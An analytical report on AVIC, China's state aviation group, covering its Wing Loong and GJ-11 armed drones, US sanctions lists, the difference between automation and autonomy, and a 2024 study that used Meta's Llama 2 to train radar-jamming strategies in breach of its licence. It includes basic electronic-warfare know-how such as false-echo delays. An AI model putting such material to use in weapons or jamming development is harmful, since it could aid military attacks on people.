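# AVIC, China's state aviation conglomerate, and its AI-enabled unmanned aircraft

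## AVIC, its drone makers and the degrees of autonomy

The Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC, 中国航空工业集团) is a state-owned group of aircraft makers and design institutes. It builds nearly all of China's home-grown military aircraft, including fighters, bombers, helicopters and drones. Two of its drones, the propeller-driven Wing Loong and the stealthy, jet-powered GJ-11, can carry weapons. AVIC's engineers also publish research on artificial intelligence for air combat, including a 2024 study that used Llama 2, a language model from the American company Meta, to train radar-jamming strategies. Much of the published evidence bears only indirectly on how much AI the drones themselves have.

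### The group and its units

In *Organization and Structure of the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC)*, Long, Corbett and Shats (2024) profiled the group and more than 170 of its subsidiaries for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre. They compare AVIC to Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Sikorsky and large parts of Boeing and Raytheon combined under one owner that also deals in cars, insurance and hotels. AVIC reported 386,000 employees in mid-2023, down from about 550,000 in 2014, partly because its engine business became a separate state company in 2016. Its operating income in 2022 was 555 billion yuan, about $78 billion. Only 25 to 37 per cent of revenue came from defence, depending on the measure.

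The group descends from an aviation bureaucracy that the People's Republic set up in 1951. In 1993 the government broke up its Ministry of Aerospace Industry, putting aircraft into AVIC and rockets and satellites into a second corporation. In 1999 it split AVIC into AVIC I, which took the fighters, bombers and medium airliners, and AVIC II, which took helicopters and smaller aircraft. It merged the two into the present group in 2008. Since January 2018 the group's sole owner has been the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), the body through which Beijing holds its large central companies.

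SASAC also appoints AVIC's leaders, and the chairman normally doubles as secretary of the company's Communist Party group. Tan Ruisong lost the chairmanship in March 2023, though some reference works still list him as chairman. As of January 2024, Long and colleagues found no named successor, and the president, Hao Zhaoping, seemed to be filling in. AVIC's managers meet the air force, its main customer, every year to plan military research priorities.

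Five AVIC units matter for its drones. Two of them are neighbours in the south-western city of Chengdu. The Chengdu Aircraft Design Institute, also called the 611 Institute, helped to develop the J-10 and J-20 fighters and the first Wing Loong. Chengdu Aircraft Industry Group builds the fighters. A separate company, AVIC (Chengdu) UAS, is responsible for the Wing Loong. Founded in 2007, it designs, builds, test-flies and services large drones, mostly for export. It is small, with 405 staff listed in Long and colleagues' directory. Chengdu Aircraft Industry Group owns about 26 per cent of it, the design institute 16 per cent, and a local car-trading firm 8 per cent. Another AVIC subsidiary, in the group's general-aviation arm, has the same short Chinese name (中航无人机), so a headline about "AVIC UAV" may refer to either company.

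The GJ-11, whose Chinese name means "Sharp Sword", comes from another part of the group. Long and colleagues list it among the aircraft of the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute (the 601 Institute), in north-east China, and describe Hongdu Aviation Industry Group, in the southern city of Nanchang, as the institute's collaborator on it. The usual account is that Shenyang designed the aircraft and Hongdu builds it. This fits the two organisations, since the institute is a design house of nearly 1,000 people, while Hongdu has more than 10,000 employees and has delivered over 5,000 aircraft, mostly trainers and attack planes. But Hongdu's role as manufacturer is less certain than Shenyang's as designer, because Long and colleagues do not say who assembles the GJ-11 and leave it out of their list of Hongdu's products.

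Several well-known Chinese drones are made by the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC), not AVIC. CASC descends from the space half of the 1993 break-up and mainly makes rockets and satellites. Its drones include the CH ("Rainbow") series and the FH-97, a jet drone meant to accompany crewed fighters, so a claim about AI in the FH-97 is evidence about CASC rather than AVIC. The two companies' drones are easy to confuse because the larger CH models look much like AVIC's Wing Loong and compete for the same foreign buyers, and both companies ultimately have the same state owner.

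### What the American lists forbid

Washington treats AVIC as part of China's military. Three departments keep lists that include it, and the lists do quite different things.

The best known is the Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States, which Section 1260H of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021 requires it to publish at least once a year. The section requires only publication, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out. The Pentagon announced a new version in February 2026, withdrew it, and issued the current one on 8 June. That version, in the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026), covers AVIC and 17 subsidiaries, including Hongdu's publicly traded company, the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute and AVIC Chengdu Aircraft, the publicly traded parent of the Chengdu manufacturer.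 It does not name AVIC (Chengdu) UAS or the Chengdu design institute. CASC's drone maker, Aerospace CH UAV, has a separate entry.

The June list also added Cirrus, a maker of light aircraft in Duluth, Minnesota, that AVIC has controlled since 2011. The designation brings no economic sanctions, according to the trade publication ch-aviation, but it has consequences under other laws. These include limits on federal contracting, export restrictions on military users, and a higher chance of being added to the Treasury's investment list, according to another law firm, Holland & Knight (2026). The Pentagon has been barred from awarding direct contracts to listed firms since 30 June 2026, according to *Pentagon Adds Cirrus Aircraft to U.S. List of Chinese Military Companies* (2026), from the news aggregator Particle.news.

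| List | What it forbids | AVIC entries that matter here | Latest record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, Section 1260H | Direct Pentagon contracts with listed firms; no general sanctions | AVIC, AVIC Chengdu Aircraft, Hongdu's listed company, Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute | June 2026 |
| Treasury, Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies | American purchases of the firms' publicly traded securities | AVIC, Hongdu | January 2024 |
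| Commerce, Entity List | Exports of goods and technology under US export rules, unless the exporter has a licence | AVIC, Chengdu Aircraft Industry Group, Hongdu | January 2024 |
| Commerce, Military End-User List | Exports of specified items without a licence | Chengdu Aircraft Industry Group | January 2024 |

Only the first row is based on a notice from 2026. The others follow Long and colleagues, and the Treasury or Commerce Department may have changed its entries since. Being on the Pentagon's list does not determine whether a company is on either of the other two. *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026), by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, describes a new requirement that the President report to Congress every two years on whether companies on the Pentagon's list qualify for the Treasury's. That requirement would make little sense if they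 qualified automatically.

American lists also leave out many AVIC organisations. Long and colleagues checked more than 200 and found fewer than a quarter on any of the lists. They warn that a seller often cannot tell that a buyer belongs to AVIC.

### Remote control, automation and autonomy

Suppose an armed drone takes off, flies 200 kilometres, circles over a road, fires a missile at a truck and returns home. A crew in a ground station may have done nearly all of this or very little of it, and three terms help describe how much the crew did.

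A drone is *remotely piloted* if a person elsewhere flies or directs it over a data link and decides when it releases a weapon. *Automation* means the aircraft carries out fixed steps without a person. *Autonomy* means it chooses what to do in situations nobody scripted.

A drone that lands itself is using automation. Its software compares its position with the correct approach path many times a second and moves the control surfaces to correct any difference, following rules that engineers wrote beforehand. Flying to a point that the operator picks on a map is also automation, since the autopilot holds the course while a person decides where to go. A drone can do both and still be remotely piloted, because a person makes the decisions about the mission and about firing the missile. A drone that identifies the military truck among the vehicles on a road, and attacks it without a person's approval,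 has autonomy in the most important decision.

The line between automated and autonomous weapons is less clear in practice than in the definitions above. Some weapons dive on any radar whose signal matches one in a stored library. No person picks the particular target, but the weapon follows a fixed rule, so it counts as automated under those definitions, however dangerous it is.

A drone's degree of autonomy also does not show how much AI it carries. An autopilot needs no machine learning, while a remotely piloted drone may carry a trained image recogniser that only draws boxes around vehicles on the operator's screen. A claim that a drone "uses AI" therefore does not establish whether a person or software chooses the target.

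Most of the AVIC research covered in this report uses one of two techniques. In *reinforcement learning*, engineers train a program by trial and error, usually in a simulator. At each step the program observes the situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. In a jamming exercise, the reward might be positive whenever the enemy radar loses track of the aircraft. Training adjusts the program to raise the expected total reward, commonly written r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁, … are the successive rewards and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The program gets better at whatever the reward measures under the simulated conditions, so if the simulated radar is cruder than a real one, the learned tactic may fail against the real one.

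A *large language model* is a program trained on a vast body of text to predict what comes next. It has billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. This ability to predict text lets it answer questions, write computer code and turn a spoken order into a structured plan. Engineers can adapt a trained model to a particular job by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on material for that job. This costs far less than training a new model from scratch.

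Some developers keep their weights private and sell access over the internet, so they can cut off a customer. Others release *open-weight models*, such as Llama 2, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Once a laboratory has a copy on its own machines, the developer cannot see what the laboratory does with it or take it back. The licence may forbid some uses, but the developer would have to go to court to enforce it.

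### What outsiders can observe

Official footage and parades offer the most direct view of the aircraft. *China Reveals Large New Stealth Fighter Drones, Collaborative Combat Aircraft*, published by Inside Unmanned Systems, notes that new types in Chinese parades have usually at least reached military testing, and that most later enter service. But an airframe on a lorry shows the drone's shape and size and almost nothing about its software. Film of a flight adds little, because a turn looks the same whether a ground crew commanded it, the drone was following a stored route or the drone chose it.

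Caroline Tirk and Eli Tirk, in a study of Chinese military drones reported by FlightGlobal, caution against assuming that units' readiness to use the drones keeps pace with the technology.

Combat use is harder to stage. A strike by an exported Wing Loong proves that the aircraft, its sensors and its missile worked together on that occasion. It does not show who selected the target, because the data link leaves no trace at the strike site and neither the buyer nor the seller has much reason to publish the control logs.

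Research papers are the only sources here that give methods and numbers, so outsiders can check the reasoning. But what works in a simulation may not work on an aircraft. An institute's name on a paper is also weak evidence of what the air force has ordered. Some of these papers may be student projects, since the Shenyang institute, for example, trains master's and doctoral students.

Reports that AVIC's design offices use language models tend to rest on what the company or its engineers have told Chinese media, and seldom include a test that others could repeat. Even if accurate, these reports are about design work, and an engineer may use a model to shape a wing without installing any part of the model in the aircraft.

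AVIC's Chinese and English publications can differ. Long and colleagues found that the Chinese version of its 2019 strategy puts serving the country and "military-civil fusion", Beijing's policy of joining civilian and defence industry, at the top, while the official English version omits both. They also found that some company websites were out of date or no longer reachable.

Western analysts fill some of these gaps by inference. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, whose analysts read the Chinese sources closely, judges that the air force has "likely" made significant progress in manned-unmanned teaming, in which a crewed aircraft and drones fly one mission together, and that combat units were helping to validate the methods as early as 2024. This judgement concerns tactics, though, and the crew directs the drones in such a team, so even a confirmed trial would not show how much the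 drones decide for themselves.

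## Wing Loong and GJ-11 in service: combat use and official footage

Foreign buyers have used the Wing Loong in combat for years, and UN investigators have identified one from its wreckage. The GJ-11 has no known combat record, and almost everything public about it comes from Chinese state media, air shows and satellite photographs.

### The Wing Loong family

A Wing Loong looks much like the American Predator and Reaper, with long straight wings, a propeller at the back, a camera turret under the nose and small missiles under the wings. It flies slowly at medium altitude for most of a day. AVIC designed it for export, and the Chinese air force then adopted its own versions, designated GJ, short for the Chinese word for "attack". The GJ-1 is the Wing Loong I and the GJ-2 is the Wing Loong II (The Diplomat, 2019).

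The newest aircraft related to the Wing Loong is the GJ-3A, which state television first showed on 4 August 2026, in the last episode of a documentary series about the armed forces. *PLA Air Force unveils three-drone system with GJ-3A debut* (Liang, 2026) quotes Wang Yanan, the editor of an aerospace magazine in Beijing, who calls it an enlarged Wing Loong for domestic use and presumes that it can fight other aircraft as well as strike ground targets.

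| Export name | Air force name | Maximum take-off weight | Endurance | Payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wing Loong I | GJ-1 | about 1.1 tonnes | about 20 hours | about 200 kg |
| Wing Loong II | GJ-2 | about 4.2 tonnes | over 20 hours | 480 kg |
| None (domestic model) | GJ-3A | over 6 tonnes (Wang's estimate) | no official figure | over 2 tonnes (Wang's estimate) |

The endurance and payload figures for the Wing Loong II come from the UN investigation described below. The other figures for the two older aircraft come from AVIC's advertising. Wang's estimates are close to AVIC's figures for the Wing Loong 3, a larger export model, and may be based on them.

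Wang did mention AI, but as part of the command network rather than the aircraft. In Wang's account, the drones are "terminals" that feed a shared information system. AI in that system weighs the available forces and proposes a plan within seconds or tens of seconds, a job that large staffs used to do mostly by hand. If Wang is right, AI could help plan a GJ-3A's mission without being aboard the aircraft. This is one commentator's description, though, with no trial or figures to support it.

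Sales figures for the Wing Loong alone are hard to find. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which tracks the arms trade, counts drones from all Chinese makers, including CASC's CH series. *Drone Transfers Data*, a summary of SIPRI's data by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that China exported 181 drones to 13 countries between 2008 and 2018, and that 163 of them could carry out strikes. Of the 181, the United Arab Emirates took 22.1 per cent (about 40 aircraft), Saudi Arabia 19.3 per cent (about 35), Egypt 15.5 per cent (about 28) and Pakistan 13.8 per cent (about 25). The same four countries were still the main buyers in 2025, when the Takshashila Institution's *The Sky’s the Limit* put the number of countries importing Chinese combat drones at about 18.

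The Week (2019), citing the state news agency Xinhua, reported that AVIC had built 100 Wing Loongs for export by December 2018. Some of these may not have been delivered, so dividing 100 by SIPRI's total would not give a reliable market share. The Week also cited an unnamed Chinese expert who said the drones had fired 3,000 times in battle and training, with an accuracy above 90 per cent. Even if that is true, a hit rate measures how accurately missiles reach their aim point, regardless of whether a person or software chose it.

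### How a crew flies one

The crew sits in a ground station, usually with one person responsible for the aircraft and another for its sensors and weapons. A data link carries their commands to the aircraft and sends back video and readings. A direct radio link needs a clear line of sight, which limits the Wing Loong II to about 200 kilometres. With a satellite link, it can operate more than 2,000 kilometres away.

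The satellite link adds a delay. Through a geostationary satellite, about 36,000 kilometres up, a command takes roughly a quarter of a second to reach the drone, and the picture takes as long to come back. Nobody can comfortably balance an aircraft by hand with half a second between moving the stick and seeing the result. The autopilot makes long-distance remote piloting practical by keeping the aircraft level and on course while the crew sets headings, heights and points to circle.

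In a typical laser-guided strike, the sensor operator finds a vehicle on the screen, keeps a laser pointed at it and gets permission to fire. One of the crew releases the missile, which steers itself towards the reflected laser light in its last few seconds. People choose the target and the moment of release.

Chinese reports often use the word "autonomous" to describe automation. Liang, for example, mentions that two reconnaissance drones, the WZ-7 and WZ-10, made "autonomous landings" at the 2024 Zhuhai air show.

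### Libya

The best-documented combat use was in Libya. In 2019 the forces of Khalifa Haftar, who controlled the east of the country, were trying to take Tripoli from the UN-recognised government. A UN arms embargo was in force, and a panel of investigators reported violations to the Security Council.

The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2019) identified the aircraft bombing for Haftar mainly from its missiles. On 20 April 2019, a strike hit the approaches to Al Aziziya, south-west of Tripoli. Photographs of the fragments showed that they came from a Chinese Blue Arrow 7 missile, and images from three more attacks that month confirmed the type. An aircraft can fire such a missile accurately only after engineers have adapted its sights, software and release system and tested the combination on a range. The Wing Loong II was the only aircraft in Libya known to have been adapted and tested for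 the Blue Arrow 7. On 3 August, a crashed Wing Loong II was found at Abu Ghrayn with five of the missiles nearby.

The Panel concluded that the United Arab Emirates had supplied the drones and missiles in breach of the embargo. It had already traced at least one Emirati Wing Loong I to the Al-Khadim airbase from June 2016. It also confirmed that neither the manufacturer nor China had delivered the Wing Loong IIs directly.

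The drones gave Haftar a considerable advantage because they carried more weapons than the government's and their crews could control them from further away, neither of which required AI. The government's main combat drone, the Turkish Bayraktar TB2, could carry 55 kilograms of weapons, compared with the Wing Loong II's 480, and at first it had to stay within 200 kilometres of its controllers. The Panel considered the Wing Loong II's satellite link even more important than its payload, because it put the whole of Libya within reach. Haftar's air strikes, some of them by Wing Loong IIs, destroyed so many TB2s that Turkey sent a third batch in August.

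The wreck at Abu Ghrayn is the loss the Panel documented in detail. The rest of the force left soon afterwards. In February 2020, the Emirates moved at least nine Wing Loong IIs from Al-Khadim to an airbase in Egypt, according to the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021).

The Panel was investigating an embargo, so its evidence about who controlled the drones is incidental, but all of it suggests that people did. The Panel confirmed that the operators used a satellite data link. It judged that running such drones took months of technical and simulator training, which was beyond the Libyan units on either side. It also noted that the ranks of six Emirati servicemen who died at Haftar's Jufra airbase in September 2019 (a captain, four warrant officers and a sergeant) would suit a drone team. The ranks are weak evidence, and a drone that chose its own targets might also use a satellite link. Still,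 remote piloting is enough to explain everything the Panel reported about the Wing Loong strikes.

### The GJ-11, from prototype to live fire

The GJ-11 is a jet-powered flying wing that carries its weapons inside to reduce its radar reflection. It has no tail fin to keep its nose pointing straight, so its flight computer has to make constant small corrections. This requires a good deal of automation, but not necessarily machine learning.

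Before 2025, the public record of the GJ-11 consisted largely of models and distant photographs. TWZ's *China's Stealthy GJ-11 'Mysterious Dragon' Soars Out Of The Shadows* (2025) dates the first flight of a much less stealthy prototype to 2013. A mock-up with a redesigned, better-hidden exhaust appeared at the Beijing parade of October 2019. In October 2022, state television broadcast an animation of a J-20 fighter leading three GJ-11s. The South China Morning Post says the broadcast disclosed a plan for the J-20, but The Aviationist (2024) says it is unclear whether the animation reflected air force plans or a graphic designer's imagination.

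Satellite photographs are better evidence than official footage because Chinese editors did not select them. They showed two GJ-11s at the Malan test base in Xinjiang in July 2024, and three at Shigatse in Tibet, near the Indian border, from 6 August to 5 September 2025. Shigatse is a busy working airfield, and TWZ considered the month-long stay there a strong sign that the GJ-11 had at least reached operational testing.

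China held a military parade on 3 September 2025. In *The Rapid Evolution of China's Air Power*, a commentary from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, Aita (2025) quotes a Chinese general who promised that everything on display would be "active-duty main battle equipment". TWZ identified the GJ-11 on show as a mock-up. Both can be right, since an air force may parade a model of an aircraft it already flies, but the parade could not prove that China's air force was already flying the GJ-11.

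Footage of the real GJ-11 appeared on 11 November 2025 in a short film for the air force's anniversary. The drone leaves its hangar, takes off and flies in formation with a J-20 and a J-16D, an electronic-warfare version of the J-16 fighter. The film also introduced a new name for the drone, Xuanlong or "Mysterious Dragon", replacing "Sharp Sword". Two months later, a scale model was on show in Abu Dhabi. The Emirates were looking for a drone to accompany their fighters, according to Army Recognition's *China showcases GJ-11 Dark Dragon at UMEX 2026* (2026).

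Guo and Liu (2026) reported in *China's GJ-21, world's first operational large armed reconnaissance stealth UAV* that a naval version, the GJ-21, made its first take-off and landing on the assault ship *Sichuan* in October 2026. Operating from a moving deck requires more accurate control than using a runway, but this is also automation, because the ship can transmit the deck's position to the aircraft.

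On 9 November 2026 state television released the closest views so far of the GJ-11 and reported that the drone had carried out its first live-fire strike. Global Times' *State media new footage offers rare, multi-angle look at GJ-11 drone* (2026) credits the strike to two operators, Shi Xiaoran and Fu Ting, who "scored a first-round hit" together with their comrades. They belong to the first group of women the air force itself trained as drone operators, and their conversion training took five months.

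The strike took place in training. A week later the commentator Zhang Xuefeng argued, in Global Times' *PLA’s drone family expands as state media details GJ-11’s combat capability* (2026), that the drone had achieved combat capability the moment its munitions struck the target. That standard is generous, because one hit on a range proves little about whether the drone could hit a defended target. Global Times also did not report the weapon, the distance, or whether the target was moving.

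Much of what has since circulated about the GJ-11 is inference of this kind. The table separates such inference from what anyone can see in official images or at shows. It draws on Zhang; Song Zhongping, another regular commentator in Chinese media; and Satam's *Our Best Look Yet at China’s GJ-11 UCAV* (2026).

| Subject | Visible | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Stealth | No tail, air intake on top, flattened rear | Radar-absorbing coating (Song); film cannot settle what the coating is made of (Satam) |
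| Size and range | A large flying wing | Wingspan of a light fighter or more, over 10 tonnes at take-off, hence long range (Zhang) |
| Weapons | Two belly bays, open with guided bombs inside at the 2021 Zhuhai show | Anti-ship weapons, and small drones that circle before diving on a target (Zhang) |
| Readiness | Take-off and formation flight | In service (state television); close to it or already there (TWZ) |

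Independent analysts differ mostly on readiness. TWZ wrote in 2025 that the anniversary film alone could not establish operational use "in any truly meaningful way". The defence publisher Janes (2025) read the parade as apparent confirmation that specialised air force and navy units were adopting the drones on show. Aita goes furthest and sees preparation for actual deployment, but reaches that view partly by taking the parade and the official explanations at face value. After the live-fire report, Newdick (2026), in *China Lifts The Veil On Its GJ-11 Mysterious Dragon Stealth UCAV*, still wrote that Beijing "touts" the strike and the teaming with J-16 and J-20 fighters.

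### Who controls the drone

The most direct statement about control comes from state television. According to Global Times' summary of the November 2026 broadcast, operators control the entire flight from a command cabin, sending instructions that manage the aircraft's attitude (how it tilts and points). Training sessions in the cabin typically last more than six hours, and a transport aircraft can carry the whole cabin to the front. The broadcast was partly a profile of two operators, so state television had a reason to emphasize their skill. But Chinese state media also like to advertise military AI, and they did not do so here.

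Song told Global Times that teaming may take two forms. In one, a fighter's crew directs drones to scout or attack. In the other, drones with highly advanced AI fight alongside the crewed aircraft as real wingmen. He said these drones are still under development. Aita, who is much more alarmed about Chinese air power, also places AI that makes strike decisions in the future, calling it "only a matter of time". Aita expects AI sooner in the two-seat J-20S, where it would help the person in the back seat process information and direct several drones.

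The 2025 formation film is harder to interpret. Its only clue about control is on the soundtrack, where a controller tells the J-20's pilot that "Xuanlong 08" has arrived at position 6, and the pilot replies that cooperation with Xuanlong is established. The Aviationist's *China Shows GJ-11 UCAV Flying with J-20 in First Public Clip* (2025) takes this as a sign that even a single-seat J-20 can work with drones, but leaves open whether the GJ-11 flew autonomously until the pilot took over or a ground crew controlled it. The Defense Post said the drone in the same footage appeared to operate "autonomously or semi-autonomously". The dialogue doesn't settle the question, because "cooperation established" might mean that the pilot now commanded the drone or only that it had arrived, and the line may have been scripted for a promotional film.

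The footage is also weak evidence of how autonomous the drone is, because formation flight, like a turn, looks the same on film whether the drone is under remote control, following a stored route or making its own decisions. In one published frame the GJ-11 is in the lead, so the fighter pilots alone may have kept the formation. Even a drone that keeps its own place beside a fighter may only be holding a planned distance, which is automation rather than autonomy.

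Cutting the data link would be a better test, provided that something unexpected happened next. Remotely piloted aircraft normally carry a stored procedure for a lost link, such as circling for a while and then flying home along a set route. A GJ-11 that came home by itself would therefore show only automation. If the testers cut the link and then switched on a radar that the mission planners hadn't known about, the drone would show autonomy in navigation by working out a new route around the radar and continuing to its target. Showing autonomy over weapons would take a harder test, in which the drone had to pick the right vehicle from a group that included decoys and fire without anyone's approval.

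Outsiders would also need to know what commands the crew was sending at the time. They could learn this from a command log matched to the flight path. Intercepted radio traffic might also help, if the drone kept reacting to unexpected events while nobody was transmitting to it. The published GJ-11 footage comes with neither a command log nor radio intercepts.

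## The Llama 2 jamming study and the dispute over open models

AVIC's best-known AI research is a simulation study from October 2024 on how an aircraft should jam a radar that is tracking it. The researchers used Llama 2, whose licence forbids military use. Their paper became part of a US debate over whether companies such as Meta should release their models' weights.

### Three accounts, probably of one paper

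Three English-language accounts of such a study appeared in late 2024 and differ on who did the work. On 1 November, Reuters reported that two AVIC researchers had used Llama 2 for "the training of airborne electronic warfare interference strategies". Dawn carried the full text as *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024). The same day, Cheung (2024) described an AVIC jamming study in *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, written for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute. Cheung cites a paper by four people, Peng Haojie, Zhang Wengyu, Chen Ruihai and Zhang Qiyue, in the Chinese *Journal of Detection & Control*. Its title (大语言模型驱动的空战自卫干扰策略训练优化) means roughly "Optimizing the training of air-combat self-defence jamming strategies, driven by a large language model".

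The third account, Stephen Chen's *J-20 designer arms electronic warfare drones with generative AI* in the South China Morning Post, credits the Chengdu Aircraft Design Institute and Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an. The Decoder's *Chinese researchers experiment with LLMs to control military drones* summarizes Chen's report and gives the same journal as Cheung, with a publication date of 24 October.

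These are probably all the same paper. The journal, month and subject match, and the Chengdu institute belongs to AVIC. The number of authors doesn't match, but an older paper helps explain why. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Framework in Geographic Coordination for Air Combat Tactical Pursuit* (2023), by Ruihai Chen, Li and colleagues, lists a Haojie Peng among its authors. Both Ruihai Chen and Peng were then at Northwestern Polytechnical, and the Chengdu institute also appears among the affiliations. If they are the same Chen and Peng as in the 2024 paper, two of its four authors came from the university, and the other two would be the AVIC researchers whom Reuters counted. But this rests on matching names in Roman letters, and none of the accounts confirms it. If there were two papers, the press claims about drones and human experts might have nothing to do with Llama 2.

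### How the two programs divide the work

A radar measures distance by sending out a pulse and timing the echo. Each microsecond of delay means another 150 metres. An aircraft can defend itself by transmitting noise on the radar's frequency, which buries the echo. It can also record the pulse and send back a copy ten microseconds late, so that a false aircraft appears 1.5 kilometres behind the real one. The radar crew may respond by changing frequency or pulse pattern, and then the jamming has to change too. Transmitting at the wrong moment reveals the aircraft's direction without protecting it.

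Reinforcement learning suits the fast part of this job, but it is weak at the start of training because the program begins with no knowledge of radar. If rewards are rare, it may go through many simulated fights before it finds anything that works. A language model trained on technical writing might supply a sensible plan from the beginning.

The accounts disagree about how Llama and reinforcement learning divide the work. According to Cheung, Llama works at the strategic level and sets the parameters for disrupting the enemy radar, while reinforcement-learning agents make quick adjustments as the enemy manoeuvres. The Decoder describes almost the opposite order, in which reinforcement learning handles the incoming sensor data and software turns the result into numbers, then into a written description. The language model reads the description and makes a decision, which more software converts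 into commands for the jammer.

The paper's title is closer to Cheung's version because it, like the words Reuters quoted, concerns the *training* of strategies. The title also allows a third arrangement, in which the language model guides the agent only during training and is not used in flight. The question can't be settled without the paper's own description of the method.

The answer would greatly affect how powerful the onboard computer must be. A small trained agent can run on modest hardware. A version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters would fill 26 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and the computer would have to read nearly all of that to produce each fragment of a word. Making ten decisions a second, at twenty fragments per decision, would mean reading about 5.2 terabytes every second. Storing the parameters less precisely could cut that to a quarter, which is still a lot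 for a drone. A jammer that acted ten times a second would therefore be much easier to build if the language model only set the general plan or stayed on the ground.

### What a 25 to 31 per cent gain means

According to Cheung, the combined system raised the reward for the jamming strategy by about 25 to 31 per cent in one simulation. Cheung takes this to mean more successful jamming and fewer wasted actions. The baseline was presumably an agent trained without the language model.

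A reward is whatever the engineers decide to count. The 2023 paper on air combat is a useful example, because two of the same people probably wrote it. In that simulation one aircraft chases another, and the basic reward is

r = α · r(angle) + β · r(distance), with α + β = 1.

The first term is largest when the pursuer's nose points at the target, and the second grows as the gap closes. An agent can therefore score well by pointing at the target and staying close, and the formula has no term for being shot down. Chen and colleagues also simplified the aircraft to a moving point and assumed that its flight controls respond quickly and accurately. These choices are reasonable for comparing training methods, which was their purpose, but they make the score a poor guide to who would win a real fight.

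The same problem arises with jamming. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each simulated fight lasts 60 seconds and the agent earns one point for every second the enemy radar cannot track the aircraft. A missile needs the radar's guidance in the last five seconds, so the aircraft survives only if the radar is not tracking it then. The old agent averages 40 points and the new one 51, a gain of 27.5 per cent.

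| Invented case | Average reward | Aircraft surviving, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 40 | 50 |
| New agent: all the extra seconds come early in the fight | 51 | 50 |
| New agent: some of the extra seconds come at the end | 51 | 60 |
| New agent: early success, but the radar crew adapts before the end | 51 | 45 |

With the same 27.5 per cent gain in reward, survival may stay level, rise by a fifth or fall by a tenth.

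The percentage also depends on where the engineers set zero on the scoring scale. If they gave both agents a bonus of 60 points for every fight, the averages would be 100 and 111, and the gain would shrink to 11 per cent. If they subtracted 30 points instead, the averages would be 10 and 21, and the gain would be 110 per cent. Neither change would affect the agents' decisions, so a figure of 25 to 31 per cent means little without the scoring rule.

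A later Chinese paper reports more informative results. *Intelligent decision-making of airborne terminal infrared composite jamming* (2026) simulates an aircraft defending itself against heat-seeking missiles with flares and a laser. The tests are still only simulations, but their measures include how often the aircraft survives, which matters directly to a pilot, and by how much the missile misses. The paper also compares the new method with a fixed set of rules and with other learning programs.

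*Frequency Point Game Environment for UAVs* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to plan the opponent's flight path in a simulation where drones try to jam one another and avoid being jammed. The opponent often earned higher rewards this way than when it flew a fixed path, and the researchers present the gain as a harder test for the defending drone inside the simulator. This is a sensible use of a reward score, and it supports a much smaller claim than the ones newspapers made about the Chengdu study.

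### The claims in the press

Chen reported that the language model could command a drone to attack enemy radar or communications. In tests, he wrote, it made better decisions than conventional reinforcement learning and experienced human experts. He called the work the first publicly disclosed research to apply such models directly to weapons. According to EurAsian Times' *China’s J-20 Mighty Dragon’s Designer Unveils “ChatGPT Military”*, which retells his report, the system makes up to ten decisions a second, compared with one or two for a person.

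The figure of ten decisions a second may not measure the language model's speed. In the 2023 air-combat simulation, the trained network also acted ten times a second, because its designers had set that rate. If the jamming study used a similar simulator, the figure could reflect the length of one simulated step. A simulator can pause between steps for as long as the language model needs, so the rate would not show that the system could decide that quickly in flight.

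Speed could also explain why the program beat human experts. Anyone who has to respond to a radar that changes several times a second will lose to a program, however good their judgement. The secondhand accounts omit the number of experts, the task and the scores, so it is impossible to tell whether the program made better choices or only faster ones.

The Decoder adds that the training material included classified combat logs, weapons inventories and manuals, most of them in Chinese. iHLS's *Electronic Warfare Drones Enhanced with AI Power* mentions technical literature and combat records but does not say that any of it was classified. The Decoder's claim is possible, since a design institute would have such documents. But China's air force has not fought an air war for decades, so the "combat logs" may well be records of exercises. Even if the data was classified, the 25 to 31 per cent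 would be no easier to interpret.

The study's link to drones comes from press accounts, though neither Reuters nor Cheung mentions it. The paper's title refers only to self-defence in air combat, which could equally mean a crewed fighter. The Chengdu institute has worked on both drones and crewed fighters, but none of the accounts connects the software with the Wing Loong, and the GJ-11 was designed in Shenyang. According to EurAsian Times, which lists chip production, miniaturization and security among the remaining problems, the researchers described the work as experimental.

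### ChatBIT

Most of the Reuters report was about a different system, ChatBIT, in which AVIC had no part. Six researchers from two institutes of the PLA's Academy of Military Science and two Beijing universities built it by fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on about 100,000 military dialogue records, so that it could answer questions and help analyse openly available intelligence. Dawn calls the base model Llama 2, while Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* calls it Llama 13B, which may mean the first version. ChatBIT scored higher than Vicuna-13B, another model derived from Llama, on tests that mainly measure how closely an answer's wording matches a reference text. Reuters could not confirm ChatBIT's abilities, and the researchers did not say whether it had entered service.

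### Meta's licence and the argument over open weights

Meta's terms forbid using Llama for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", or for developing weapons. The ban applies to any user, so it covers AVIC even though AVIC is a company rather than part of the armed forces. Training a program to jam radars in air combat is clearly a military use.

Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use by the PLA was "unauthorised and contrary to our acceptable use policy". A spokesperson added that one outdated American model was "irrelevant" when China was already investing more than a trillion dollars to overtake the United States in AI. Both statements can be true, but only the spokesperson's defends releasing the model's weights.

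Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that ChatBIT's makers had achieved much. She called their 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of word fragments used to train most such models. This is a fair reason to doubt that ChatBIT had learned much about military affairs, but a weaker argument about the risk of open weights. Meta had already done the general training, so ChatBIT's makers needed only enough records to adapt the result.

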